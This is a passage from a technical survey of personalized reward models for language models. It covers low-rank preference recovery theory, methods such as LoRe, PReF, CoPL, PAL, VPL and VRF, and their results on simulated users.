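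Lu and Negahban limit the size of individual scores because they want to recover the scores, not only predict choices. Suppose all scores are zero except that one user has a score of 1 for one item and −1 for another. Almost no randomly chosen comparison would involve those scores, so finding them would require asking nearly every possible question. Under their assumptions, the error in the table is at most proportional to √(rd log d / n), where n is the number of comparisons and d is the average of N and M. In simulations with 100 to 250 users, an equal number of items, and rank 4, the error shrank at this rate.

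Park and colleagues express their result as a number of comparisons per user:

r(1 + M/N) log²(N + M).

They also prove that no method can always succeed with fewer than about r(1 + M/N) comparisons per user. For the Netflix Prize's 480,189 users and 17,770 films, with a rank of 20, this comes to 21. Learning each user's tastes separately would take on the order of rM log M comparisons per user, or 3.5 million. These figures show only how the requirement grows, since the formulas omit constants, and including the logarithmic factor alone would multiply 21 by about 170.

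The proof by Park and colleagues starts from the fact that the fitted table has the lowest loss on the collected comparisons. They therefore need to show that, for every candidate table at once, the loss on the collected comparisons is close to the expected loss on all possible ones. The two losses can differ if a table fits chance patterns in the sample. To measure how closely a table can fit such patterns, they replace people's choices with coin flips and calculate how well any table with a limited nuclear norm could match the flips.

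The best match equals the limit on the nuclear norm times the largest singular value of a table in which each cell is the sum of the random signs for one user and item. The last step is to show that this singular value is small, because random signs scattered over many users and items rarely form a pattern. The sampling must not be too uneven, because if a few cells took part in most of the comparisons, their sums could become large. Averaged over n comparisons, the possible discrepancy is proportional to √(r(N + M)/n), apart from the logarithmic factor.

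Park and colleagues found that, on real film ratings, their personalized model can do worse than a single ranking for everyone when it has little data per user. They measured how well the ten top-ranked films matched the user's ratings, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Netflix ratings per user in training | Single ranking | Personalized ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.761 | 0.713 |
| 50 | 0.764 | 0.764 |
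| 100 | 0.766 | 0.801 |

Twenty ratings can produce up to 190 pairs, but these pairs overlap heavily and contain much less information than 190 separate questions.

### More raters or more comparisons from each

The recovery theorems cover only people already in the table. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) studies how well performance on a group of raters predicts performance on the population they come from. In their setup, N raters are a random sample of the population, and each compares k pairs of responses to prompts typical of that rater.

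Take any fixed model, and let L be its average loss over the population and L̂ its average loss on the collected data, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|L − L̂| ≤ (1/3N) [g + √(g² + 18gN(W/k + B))], where g = ln(2/δ).

W is the variance of the loss among one rater's comparisons, averaged over raters. B is the variance of the average loss across raters. The formula follows from treating each rater's average loss as a single observation. These N observations are independent, and each has variance W/k + B. Collecting more comparisons per rater shrinks W/k but leaves B unchanged.

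The table shows the bound for invented values of W = 0.04 and B = 0.01, with δ = 0.05.

| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Total comparisons | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.274 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.047 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.042 |

A thousand comparisons from a thousand people give a tighter bound than 100,000 comparisons from a hundred people. Barreto and colleagues point out that, for a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each rater makes only one.

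However, that is poor advice for learning individual tastes. If every rater makes only one comparison, the data can't show whether people who prefer formal answers for one prompt also prefer them for another. Rater identities then add nothing, and developers could discard them as they do when training a pooled reward model. At least some raters have to make several comparisons for the model to learn which tastes go together. The bound describes how closely measured loss tracks population loss, not how much one choice reveals about a person.

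Barreto and colleagues extend the bound to a model chosen by training. This bound grows with the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different models under consideration. In their general estimate, this logarithm is proportional to the number of users times the number of prompts times the square of the number of possible responses. The number of possible text responses is astronomically large, so the result supports recruiting more raters but doesn't show how many would be enough. They also note that if everyone agrees, distinguishing between users cannot improve the best achievable loss and may increase the amount of data needed.

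Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, obtain more specific numbers for a model that describes each response by an embedding of D numbers and each user as a mixture of r typical tastes. For users in the training data, the excess loss is at most proportional to

√((D² + rD + rN) / (Nk)),

ignoring logarithms. Once N exceeds D², this is roughly √(r/k), so each person needs on the order of r comparisons. The number of people required can be large, since D² is a million for an embedding of 1,000 numbers. For a new user, the bound is the sum of √((D² + Dr²)/N) and √(r/k). More comparisons from the new user reduce only the second term, while the first depends on how many people took part in training.

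The raters' tastes also have to vary enough to cover what later users care about. If no rater cares about formality, the system can't learn from their choices how responses differ in formality, and it will make poor predictions for a later user who does care. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026), diversity among users is the condition for learning a reward model of this kind. In a simulation with ten sufficiently varied users, a system that favored whichever response currently looked best made serious mistakes only early on.

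### Different embeddings with the same predictions

In the earlier example with two basis reward functions, R₁ measured accuracy and R₂ formality. The formal answer had the values (2, 1) and the casual answer (2, −1), while Ana's weights were (1, 1) and Ben's were (1, −1). We can replace the two functions with their sum, R₁ + R₂, and their difference, R₁ − R₂. The formal answer's values then become (3, 1) and the casual answer's (1, 3). If Ana's weights become (1, 0) and Ben's (0, 1), all four scores stay the same. The first basis function now gives Ana's score for an answer and the second gives Ben's, instead of measuring accuracy and formality.

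The same change is possible with any invertible matrix A. Replace every item embedding q by A⁻¹q and every user embedding p by Aᵀp. The new score is

(Aᵀp)·(A⁻¹q) = pᵀAA⁻¹q = p·q.

Predictions stay the same because they depend only on this product. Comparisons determine the embeddings even less, since adding the same vector to the item embeddings of all responses to one prompt changes their scores but not the differences between them.

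The similarity between two user embeddings can change even when every prediction stays the same. Ana's original weights (1, 1) and Ben's (1, −1) are at right angles, which suggests that the two users have nothing in common. Doubling the values of R₂ and halving its weights changes no predictions, but it turns the embeddings into (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), which are 53 degrees apart, so the users now look fairly similar. Clusters of users, or labels for the entries of a user embedding, may therefore depend on which of many equivalent solutions the training reached.

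Eldagla and colleagues write LoRe's score as e(x, y)ᵀVw, where e(x, y) is a fixed embedding of the prompt and response, the columns of V are the basis directions, and w contains the user's weights. Replacing V with VA and w with A⁻¹w, for any invertible matrix A, can change w but not the product Vw. Researchers can therefore compare users more safely by Vw, which is each user's own direction in the space of text embeddings, than by w.

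Regularization removes some of the freedom. Penalizing the squared lengths of the vectors prevents arbitrary stretching but still allows rotations, because they don't change lengths. Bose et al. and Chen et al. instead require each user's weights to be nonnegative and add up to 1. Ana's weights of (1, 0) and Ben's of (0, 1) satisfy this rule, but their original weights do not. The rule also limits which users the model can represent. If Ana's and Ben's scores were the basis functions, every other user's score would have to lie between theirs, so the model could not represent someone who prefers formal answers more strongly than Ana does.

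### The assumptions applied to generated text

The recovery theorems assume that the same items appear in many comparisons. Language-model data is closer to the case where every comparison shows two newly written responses, because different users' comparisons have little overlap. In that case, each comparison adds one answer and 2r unknowns, r for each new response's embedding, so collecting more data adds unknowns faster than answers and doesn't bring the problem closer to a solution.

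Neighbor methods drop the low-rank assumption but still need overlap between users. The method in *Nonparametric Preference Completion* (2017) guesses at random when it finds no suitable users for a pair of items.

Computing item embeddings from the text keeps the number of parameters from growing with the number of responses. If LoRe trains only a final layer on text embeddings of 1,000 numbers, five basis reward functions require 5,000 shared parameters and five per user. The guarantee then depends on which texts people compare. Chen and colleagues assume that the embeddings of the compared items are independent and spread evenly in all directions. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic, so their embeddings are unlikely to meet this assumption.

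Random sampling of users and pairs is also unrealistic. When people write their own prompts, only one person may judge each response. The unevenness factor κ then equals the number of users. Park and colleagues' error bound is proportional to κ, so it is 1,000 times weaker with 1,000 users. Barreto and colleagues avoid this problem by letting each rater have their own distribution of prompts, but they still need the raters to be a random sample of the eventual users.

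Developers also choose which responses to show. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) studies comparisons in which one response is the best of several drafts. There, the amount of data needed depends on the margin, which is the difference between the true scores, and on how well the comparisons connect the items. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) gives a bound of this kind. For any threshold t, the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly is at least

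(share of pairs with a margin of at least t) − cE / (t²λ),

where c is a constant, E grows with the complexity of the model and shrinks with the amount of data, and λ measures connectivity. Two good drafts may have nearly equal scores, so their order is hard to learn. Park and colleagues saw the same effect with films, where their predictions were more accurate for pairs whose ratings differed by at least two stars. Comparisons never link responses to different prompts, so only the shared text encoder connects them.

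The Bradley-Terry model is easier to give up than the assumption of low rank. Gunasekar and Koyejo (2016), in *Preference Completion from Partial Rankings*, fit the order of the items directly, without assuming how the scores arise, but they still limit the nuclear norm. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) treats low rank as an approximation that results from the smooth curve linking tastes to choices. In Lu and Negahban's theorem, halving the error takes four times as many comparisons if the table has exactly rank r. If the table is only close to rank r, halving the part of the bound due to the layers beyond the first r takes sixteen times as many.

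The evidence that a few factors explain people's preferences between texts is partly circular. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) justifies a low-rank model by citing earlier work, including LoRe. But LoRe assumes low rank and supports it only indirectly, through the accuracy of its predictions. Prompts are also open-ended, unlike a catalogue of films. People who agree about poems may disagree about legal advice, so a rank that is high enough for one set of prompts may be too low for another. Raising the rank covers more kinds of disagreement but proportionally increases the number of comparisons needed from each user.

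## Replacing the list of items with a text encoder

Matrix factorization can learn a vector for a film because many people rate the same film. The average film in the Netflix Prize had about 5,650 ratings, but a response from a language model may have only one reader, which leaves almost no data for learning a vector. Per-user reward models instead compute the item's vector (its embedding) with a text encoder, a neural network that turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers.

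### How many people judge each item

The table compares the Netflix data with three datasets built for per-user reward models. An item is a film in the Netflix data and a pair of responses to one prompt in the others.

| Data | Users | Items | Judgments per item | Share of table filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix Prize | 480,189 | 17,770 | 5,650 | 1.2% |
| CoPL, two groups of users | 10,000 | 25,993 | 3 | 0.03% |
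| CoPL, four groups of users | 10,000 | 25,993 | 6 | 0.06% |
| PRISM, relabeled for PReF | 1,500 | 2,262 | 50 | 3% |

In the two-group simulation in *CoPL*, each user judges 8 pairs, which makes 80,000 choices in all, or about 3 per pair.

Real comparisons can overlap even less. PRISM contains feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on their conversations with language models. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) report that they could not use the original data for their method, PReF, because PRISM's collection procedure prevents users and prompts from overlapping. Instead, they gave the participants' descriptions of themselves to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and had it choose as each participant might, with 50 simulated participants for every pair. The simulated choices fill a larger share of the table than the Netflix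 ratings did, but 50 judgments per pair is less than 1% of the number of ratings the average film had.

Suppose that no response appears in more than one comparison. Let pᵤ be the embedding of user u, and let z be the item embedding of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. A model with a separate vector for every response minimizes

Σ log(1 + exp(−pᵤ·z)),

plus a penalty on each vector. Each z occurs in only one term, together with the embedding of the one user who made that comparison. The total therefore splits into separate sums, one per user, with no unknowns in common. A million comparisons by other people would not change this user's embedding at all. The user's own choices reveal little either, because training can fit any choice by pointing z in the same direction as pᵤ, whatever pᵤ happens to be.

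A text encoder gives all these sums a common part. If every pair has only one judge, one user's choices can improve predictions for another only through that common part.

### LoRe: shared scores from a frozen encoder

Bose and colleagues start from an existing reward model and remove its final layer. What remains turns a prompt x and response y into an embedding e(x, y) of 4,096 numbers. They leave this encoder frozen, meaning that training does not change it. In place of the old final layer, which computed one score, LoRe has a layer that computes r scores:

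R(x, y) = Vᵀe(x, y),

where V is a table of numbers with 4,096 rows and r columns. Each column defines one basis reward function. User u's score for the response is wᵤ·R(x, y), where the r weights in wᵤ are nonnegative and add up to 1.

Training fits V and all the weights together by minimizing

Σᵤ (1/nᵤ) Σ log(1 + exp(−wᵤ·Vᵀz)).

The inner sum runs over the nᵤ comparisons that user u made. z is now the difference between two encoder outputs, e(x, chosen) − e(x, rejected). Bose and colleagues pick r from values between 2 and 50 by checking predictions on held-out comparisons.

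Suppose response A scores (2, 0) on two basis reward functions and response B scores (1, 2). Gwen's weights are (0.8, 0.2), so she scores A at 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 and B at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives her a 60% chance of choosing A. Hugo's weights are (0.2, 0.8), so his scores are 0.4 and 1.8, and he has a 20% chance of choosing A. With equal weights, the scores are 1 and 1.5 and the chance is 38%, which gets Gwen's favorite wrong and understates Hugo's preference for B.

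Now a language model writes a third response, C, and the encoder and V give it the values (3, −1). Its score is 2.2 for Gwen, higher than both other responses, and −0.2 for Hugo, lower than both. Nobody has judged C, and an item table would have no entry for it.

We can trace how Gwen's choices affect Hugo's scores. Leaving aside the factor 1/nᵤ, one training step on a choice by user u changes V to V + γs zwᵤᵀ, where γ is the step size and s is the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice. For another user v and any text with embedding e′, the score then changes by

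γs (wᵤ·wᵥ)(z·e′).

The effect is the product of two similarities, one between the users' weights and one between the texts. wᵤ·wᵥ is 0.32 for Gwen and Hugo and 0.68 for Gwen with herself, so each of Gwen's choices moves Hugo's scores about half as far as her own.

An item table is a special case of the same formula. If an encoder had one output for every possible response, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for all others, V would hold a separate vector for each response, and z·e′ would be zero for every text outside the compared pair. A real encoder gives different texts related embeddings, so the model can generalize from a choice between two of them to others.

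LoRe inherits the product of user and item vectors from matrix factorization, but it constrains the user embeddings differently, by not allowing negative weights. The dot product of two users' weights, wᵤ·wᵥ, is therefore never negative. This means a training step on Gwen's choice that raises her score for a text can't directly lower Hugo's score for it, however opposed their tastes are. Eldagla and colleagues point out that LoRe needs two basis functions, one the negative of the other, to represent people who like and dislike the same quality. One function would be enough if weights could be negative.

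The rule for the weights also does not pull users with little data toward an average, as the Netflix penalty did. Suppose Hugo has made only one comparison, in which he chose A. A leads by 1 on the first basis function and trails by 2 on the second, so the best-fitting weights are (1, 0). For any single comparison, the exact solution puts all the weight on whichever basis function most favors the chosen response. Stopping training early would soften this, but nothing in the published objective does.

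LoRe also differs from the Netflix models in dividing by nᵤ, which gives every user the same total weight. The Netflix models summed errors over ratings, so a customer with 10,000 ratings had a thousand times as much influence on the film vectors as a customer with ten. Under LoRe's weighting, people who provide few comparisons influence the basis functions as much as those who provide many, but an accidental choice by someone with two comparisons counts 50 times as much as one by someone with a hundred. Eldagla and colleagues pool all comparisons in their own model, so people count in proportion to the data they provide.

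### PReF: factorizing a table of choices

PReF stays closer to the original table. Shenfeld and colleagues give each user a row and each pair of responses a column, and enter 1 if the user chose the first response and 0 if the user chose the second. The chance of choosing the first response follows the Bradley-Terry model with a score difference of wᵤ·φ, where

φ = R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂).

As in LoRe, wᵤ is the user embedding and R contains the basis reward functions, but here the weights can have either sign.

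If the probability P of each choice were known, taking log(P / (1 − P)) would give a table of the products wᵤ·φ, which singular value decomposition could factor exactly. But the data contain only single choices, which put each P at 0 or 1, where the logarithm is infinite. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore use the decomposition only as a starting point, in three steps.

1. They factor the table of zeros and ones, keep its r largest layers, and divide each layer's singular value evenly between the user vectors and the pair vectors. Tables with gaps need an approximate version of the decomposition.
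2. They train a neural network to compute these pair vectors from the text, by minimizing the squared error. The network can then compute basis values for responses outside the table.
3. They adjust the network and the user vectors together to minimize Σ log(1 + exp(−wᵤ·φ)) + λΣ‖wᵤ‖², with φ taken as the chosen response minus the rejected one.

The starting point is rough, and the third step has to correct it. If the layers reproduced the table exactly, a recorded 1 would become a score difference of 1, which corresponds to a 73% chance, and a recorded 0 would become an even chance when it should be a low one. Even so, starting from random vectors instead made the results vary much more between training runs, especially for new users. In the Netflix Prize, by contrast, random starting points had seldom led to poor results.

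Suppose each pair has only one judge and the empty cells contain zeros. Then no two users' rows have a 1 in the same column, so each layer of the decomposition belongs to a single user. If we keep only the r largest layers, the r users with the most recorded ones each get a vector with one nonzero number, and everyone else gets a vector of zeros. Leaving out the empty cells does not help, because many different vectors for a pair would then fit its single choice. Shenfeld and colleagues call the learning problem "ill-posed" unless several users have judged the same pair.

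LoRe can still train on data without overlap, because its objective needs only the encoder's embeddings. Its frozen encoder fixes in advance which texts resemble each other, whereas a more flexible network that can give any two texts unrelated vectors behaves much like an item table. PReF's third step could also run without overlap, but it would have to learn both the users' tastes and the features of the text from choices about items that no two users share.

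Overlap has another use that no encoder can replace. If Gwen and Hugo never judge the same pair, a difference between their choices may come from their prompts rather than their tastes. Eldagla and colleagues faced a version of this problem when designing simulated users. If they had written separate responses for each user, every user would have preferred the response written for them, and one scoring function that detected tailored responses could have predicted all the choices. Instead, they wrote 20 responses to each of 60 prompts and had all the users judge the same pool.

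PReF inherits the squared penalty on user vectors, but not the one on item vectors. In principle, this leaves a way around it, since doubling all the basis functions and halving all the weights cuts the penalty to a quarter without changing any prediction. Shenfeld and colleagues report that the penalty stabilizes training all the same, perhaps because they stop after 500 or 1,000 steps. Eldagla and colleagues avoid the problem by penalizing the product. With w̄ for the common part of the weights and δᵤ for a user's deviation from it, they add

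λ₁‖Vw̄‖² + λ₂ (1/N) Σ‖Vδᵤ‖²

to the loss, where N is the number of users. Doubling V and halving the weights leaves this penalty unchanged. It also restores shrinkage in a useful form, since a user with few comparisons stays close to the population's scores and not to a score of zero for everything.

### CoPL: learning users from a graph and responses from text

CoPL derives user embeddings from overlap between users in its first stage and scores responses from their text in its second. The first stage draws a graph with a node for every user and every surveyed response. When a user prefers one response to another, the graph gains a positive link from the user to the chosen response and a negative link to the rejected one.

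Every node starts with a random vector of 512 numbers. In each of four rounds, a user's vector hᵤ is replaced by

ψ(W₀hᵤ + Σ⁺ α(W₁hᵧ + W₂(hᵧ⊙hᵤ)) + Σ⁻ β(W₃hᵧ + W₄(hᵧ⊙hᵤ))).

Here hᵧ is the vector of a response. The sum Σ⁺ runs over the responses the user chose, and Σ⁻ over those the user rejected. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry, and ψ is a simple nonlinear function. The factors α and β reduce the effect of nodes with many links. The matrices W₀ to W₄ are learned in training and are the same for all users in a given round. Each response's vector is updated in the same way, using the vectors of the users linked to that response.

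Repeating the rounds makes such sparse data usable. When each user judges 8 of 25,993 pairs of responses, the chance that two given users have judged the same pair is about 1 in 400, so GroupLens could not have computed a correlation between most users. But each user shares a pair with about 25 of the 10,000 others, and each of those shares one with about 25 more. After two rounds, a user's vector contains information from the about 25 people who judged the same responses, and after four rounds, from several hundred more.

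The predicted score in this stage is hᵤ·hᵧ, and the training loss is the Bradley-Terry loss plus a squared penalty. This is the same objective as in Bayesian Personalized Ranking, except that the vectors have passed through the graph and the choices are real comparisons. As with that method, the model can't score new items, which here are responses outside the graph.

The second stage therefore keeps the user vectors, drops the response vectors, and trains a language model to score texts. Training billions of parameters separately for each user would be impractical, so CoPL uses low-rank adapters. An adapter keeps a matrix of the language model fixed and adds the product of two smaller matrices to it. For a 2,000 × 2,000 matrix, the smaller matrices could be 2,000 × 8 and 8 × 2,000, which together contain 32,000 numbers instead of 4 million.

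CoPL has one adapter that all users share and eight more, called experts, that they don't. For user u, the matrix W becomes

W + AₛBₛ + gₖAₖBₖ.

AₛBₛ is the shared adapter and AₖBₖ is the chosen expert. A small network scores each of the eight experts from the user embedding, and the model uses only the highest-scoring one, multiplied by its weight gₖ. Different layers of the language model can select different experts for the same user. Users with similar embeddings tend to get the same experts, so their comparisons train the same parameters.

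CoPL changes the form of the model more than LoRe or PReF does. In LoRe and PReF, scores are linear in the user's weights, so a user whose weights are halfway between Gwen's and Hugo's gets scores halfway between theirs. In CoPL, a small change in the user's embedding can switch experts and change the score abruptly. CoPL also depends more on overlap than LoRe does. If only one user judged each pair, the graph would split into separate clusters, each containing one user and the responses that user judged, and no information could pass between users in the first stage.

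### PAL and VPL

Researchers usually compare these methods with two others. PAL, by Chen and colleagues, represents each user by an ideal point, a mixture of a few prototype points shared by everyone. A small network on top of an encoder gives each response a position f, and the score is −‖f − a‖², where a is the position of the user's ideal point. The difference between the scores of two responses is

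2a·(f₁ − f₂) − (‖f₁‖² − ‖f₂‖²).

The first term is a product of user and item vectors, as in matrix factorization, and the second is an item offset that is the same for everyone. In another version of PAL, the prototypes depend on the prompt and the score is a plain product. Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of their formula wᵤ·R(x, y).

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces VPL, which replaces the list of users as well as the list of items. A second encoder takes some of a user's comparisons and computes a probability distribution over possible user embeddings. The reward model scores a response using an embedding drawn from that distribution. Training minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution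 is from a prior. If the embedding is a single number with mean m and variance v, and the prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the divergence is ½(m² + v − log v − 1). The m² term is the familiar squared penalty, while the terms in v discourage the encoder from producing a narrower distribution than the choices justify. Poddar and colleagues also had to limit the range of the scores, because comparisons give little information about scale. Without a limit, some users can end up with far larger scores than others, which disrupts later training of a language model on those scores.

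With five basis functions and 1,000 users, LoRe trains 25,480 parameters, compared with about 2.4 million each for PAL and VPL in the versions that Bose and colleagues tested. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compares LoRe, PReF, PAL and VPL at about 2.8 million parameters each, using the same frozen embeddings. Since all four methods receive the same information about the text, any differences in their results come from how they represent users.

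### What the encoder leaves out

An encoder removes the cold-start problem for items, at least formally, because the model can score a response for every known user as soon as the response exists. A reward model needs this to choose among new drafts. Scoring also takes little compute in LoRe, because the encoder processes each text once and each further user requires only r multiplications.

However, the model can then distinguish users only by their preferences for qualities the encoder represents. If two responses have the same embedding, then z = 0 and the model gives them equal scores for every user, whatever the weights. More comparisons can't change this while the encoder is frozen. More often, a quality affects the embedding only slightly. V then needs large entries to detect it, and these also amplify accidental differences between texts.

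Matrix factorization for films did not have this limit, because it learned the differences between films from the ratings alone. A film's vector could also improve as more ratings came in. A generated response is usually judged only once, so if the encoder misrepresents it, there are no later ratings of that response to correct its vector. The encoder will make the same mistake with similar responses, for every user.

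Eldagla and colleagues provide some evidence on how much an encoder can merge different qualities. They had a language model write responses that were high or low in each of eleven qualities, such as fluency or safety, and computed the average difference between the embeddings of the high and low responses for each quality. By one measure, the eleven differences spanned only about 3.5 independent directions. The directions for "safety" and "values" were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.98, so a linear model on this encoder would have trouble representing someone who cares about one and not the other. However, the responses may have varied in several qualities at once, so the encoder could be better at separating them than these results suggest.

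In *CoPL*, too, the text seems harder to learn than the users. In the two-group simulation, the graph correctly predicted about 85% of held-out choices between surveyed responses, but the text model got only 64% right on new pairs. Even a model that knew each user's group got only 65%. *CoPL* suggests that its small language models missed subtle differences in style.

The obvious remedy is to let training change the encoder. Bose and colleagues describe a version of LoRe that adjusts the earlier layers with adapters, and PAL has a variant that trains the whole encoder. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* drops the shared representation and assumes only that the table of all users' reward-model parameters has low rank. For a linear layer on frozen embeddings, this is much the same as LoRe, because LoRe gives user u the parameters Vwᵤ, and a table of such vectors has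 rank at most r. The method is more flexible when deeper layers can differ between users. But the extra parameters have to be estimated from the same few comparisons, and a sufficiently flexible encoder can memorize individual texts much as an item table would.

A failure to find individual tastes, like the one Eldagla and colleagues reported for PRISM and Community Alignment, is therefore hard to interpret. They used a single frozen encoder. Their method recovered tastes they had planted, but they had defined those tastes as directions in the encoder's embeddings. Real people may have tastes that this encoder represents weakly or not at all.

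## Experiments with simulated users

Researchers often simulate users because a per-user reward model is easiest to check when they know exactly what each user wants. Simulated users can also all judge the same responses, an overlap that most collections of real comparisons lack. Most of the evidence on the models from the previous section comes from four simulations.

| Simulation | How users choose | Users | Comparisons per user |
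|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | By a weighted mixture of ten reward models | 1,000 seen, 1,000 unseen | 45 seen, 9 unseen |
| UltraFeedback-P | By one quality, such as honesty | 10,000 seen, 100 unseen | 8 or 16 |
| Attributes | GPT-4o plays someone with two assigned traits | 84 | 100 |
| Relabeled PRISM | GPT-4o plays a real participant | 1,500 | about 75 |

### Mixtures of ten reward models

PersonalLLM has 10,402 prompts, each with responses from eight language models, and ten existing reward models have scored every response. To create a user, Bose and colleagues draw ten nonnegative weights that add up to 1 and take the weighted average of each response's ten scores. For each prompt, they pair the responses with the highest and lowest averages and record the higher-scoring one as the user's choice.

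Each simulated user's weights on the ten reward models come from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how evenly the weight is spread. At α = 0.001, the setting labeled "very diverse", about 98% of users have more than 90% of their weight on a single reward model. The share is 82% at α = 0.01 and 14% at α = 0.1. At α = 0.001, then, almost every user closely matches one of the ten reward models. The 1,000 seen users fall into ten types of about 100 each, and the unseen users belong to the same ten types.

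On these users, who were the most diverse, LoRe predicted 93.8% of choices on new prompts, compared with 86.4% for the pooled model, so it made a little under half as many errors. The gap narrowed as the users became more alike, to 94.1% against 87.5% at α = 0.01 and 96.0% against 93.2% at α = 0.1. The pooled model predicts this accurately because the ten reward models mostly agree on which of eight responses is best and which is worst.

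A later test with the same kind of users did not reproduce that lead. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* introduces a method called VRF and compares it with five others. The table shows the percent accuracy in both tests at α = 0.001.

| Method | Bose et al., seen | Bose et al., unseen | 2026 test, seen | 2026 test, unseen |
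|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 86.3 | 86.4 | 90.3 | 90.5 |
| VPL | 86.4 | 86.5 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| PAL | 85.0 | 86.5 | 88.8 | 89.3 |
| LoRe | 94.3 | 93.3 | 89.4 | 88.6 |
| PReF | – | – | 94.4 | 81.1 |
| VRF | – | – | 95.6 | 95.1 |

In the 2026 test, the pooled model beat LoRe. That test used a fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small general-purpose language model, as its encoder, whereas Bose and colleagues used frozen embeddings from a model already trained to score responses. The ten simulated judges are themselves reward models, so those embeddings may already represent the qualities on which the judges differ. Tuning could also matter. The new method performed best in both papers, and Bose and colleagues chose LoRe's rank by validation but ran VPL with its original settings, which its developers had chosen for other data.

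Bose and colleagues also saw signs of overfitting in VPL, whose accuracy at α = 0.01 fell from 93.9% on seen users to 84.1% on unseen ones. At the other two values of α, VPL was slightly more accurate on unseen users, and in the 2026 test it scored 87.3% and 87.4% for the two groups at α = 0.01. The single drop is weak evidence of overfitting, because VPL has no separate parameters for each user that it could overfit, and a general weakness with new users should have shown up at the other values of α as well.

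PReF's drop is more convincing because it appeared at every level of diversity: from 94.4% to 81.1%, from 94.0% to 82.4%, and from 94.3% to 90.4%. A likely cause is that few users judged the same pairs. The seen users made 45,000 choices on 9,402 prompts, about five per prompt, and users of different types often got different pairs for the same prompt. The two datasets in PReF's own experiments had 84 and 50 judgments for every pair.

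### Representing uncertainty about a user

LoRe and PReF estimate one set of weights for each user, whether the user has made three comparisons or three hundred. VRF represents a user by a bell curve over possible tastes. An encoder turns each of the user's comparisons into a mean mᵢ and a variance vᵢ, in a space of 64 dimensions, and VRF combines them in each dimension by

m = Σ(mᵢ/vᵢ) / Σ(1/vᵢ) and v = 1 / Σ(1/vᵢ).

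Suppose one comparison gives a mean of 1 with variance 1, and another gives a mean of 0 with variance 0.25. The second counts four times as much, so the combined mean is 0.2 and the combined variance is also 0.2. More comparisons reduce the variance further.

Next, VRF compares the user's curve with a few shared curves, each linked to one basis reward function. The distance between two curves is the squared difference of their means plus the squared difference of their standard deviations, averaged over the dimensions. The closer a shared curve is, the more weight its basis function gets. As in LoRe, the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1.

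Finally, VRF makes its predictions less confident when the basis functions disagree. Let d be the weighted average of the score differences that the basis functions give for a pair, and let s² be the weighted variance of those differences. The chance of choosing the first response is then

1 / (1 + exp(−d / √(1 + πs²/8))).

If two basis functions have equal weight and give differences of 3 and −1, the mean d is 1 and the variance s² is 4. The usual formula would give a 73% chance, but VRF gives 65%. Response pairs with high variance also change the model less during training.

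This captures uncertainty only partly. The combined variance v depends on the number of comparisons and their individual variances, but not on whether the comparisons point in the same direction. A user who makes contradictory choices can therefore get as narrow a curve as a consistent user. The contradictions matter later if they place the user's mean between several shared curves, which spreads the weights. But a user with mixed tastes also gets spread-out weights, and the formula treats both users as uncertain. A wide curve also doesn't necessarily pull a user toward the average. If all the shared curves have the same width, the difference between that width and the user's adds the same amount to every distance, and the weights don't change.

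VRF's accuracy on the most diverse PersonalLLM users was 95.3%, averaged over seen and unseen users. The table shows the effect of changing one part at a time.

| Version of VRF | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 95.3% |
| Plain average of a user's comparisons, ignoring their variances | 94.9% |
| No penalty on the users' curves | 93.3% |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 92.6% |
| No term to keep the shared curves apart | 91.7% |

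Weighting a user's comparisons by their certainty added only 0.4 percentage points, while keeping the shared curves apart added 3.6. Much of VRF's advantage therefore seems to come from learning distinct types of taste, not from tracking how much is known about each user. A test of calibration, which measures whether predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, compared VRF only with the pooled model. On PersonalLLM, the average calibration error was 1.0 percentage points for VRF and 1.6 for the pooled model, but VRF's error varied between runs by about as much as its average.

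### Reading the text or identifying the user

In UltraFeedback-P, the difficulty seems to come more from the texts than from the users. The underlying dataset, UltraFeedback, contains ratings of responses for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. Each simulated user judges by only one of these ratings. One version has two groups of users, one for helpfulness and one for honesty, and another has four, one for each quality.

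*CoPL* tests its two stages separately. The graph predicts held-out choices between responses in the simulated users' survey, while the text model predicts choices between responses outside it. The oracle in the table is a set of text models, one per group, each trained on its group's choices for every survey pair. It does not need to infer which group a user belongs to. All the text models in the table build on Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google.

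| Simulation | Graph, survey responses | CoPL's text model, new pairs | Oracle, new pairs | Pooled model, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, 8 choices each | 84.8% | 63.8% | 64.5% | 61.8% |
| Two groups, 8 on average | 84.3% | 63.5% | 64.5% | 61.8% |
| Four groups, 16 choices each | 90.0% | 62.6% | 61.5% | 56.2% |
| Four groups, 16 on average | 87.7% | 62.1% | 61.5% | 56.2% |

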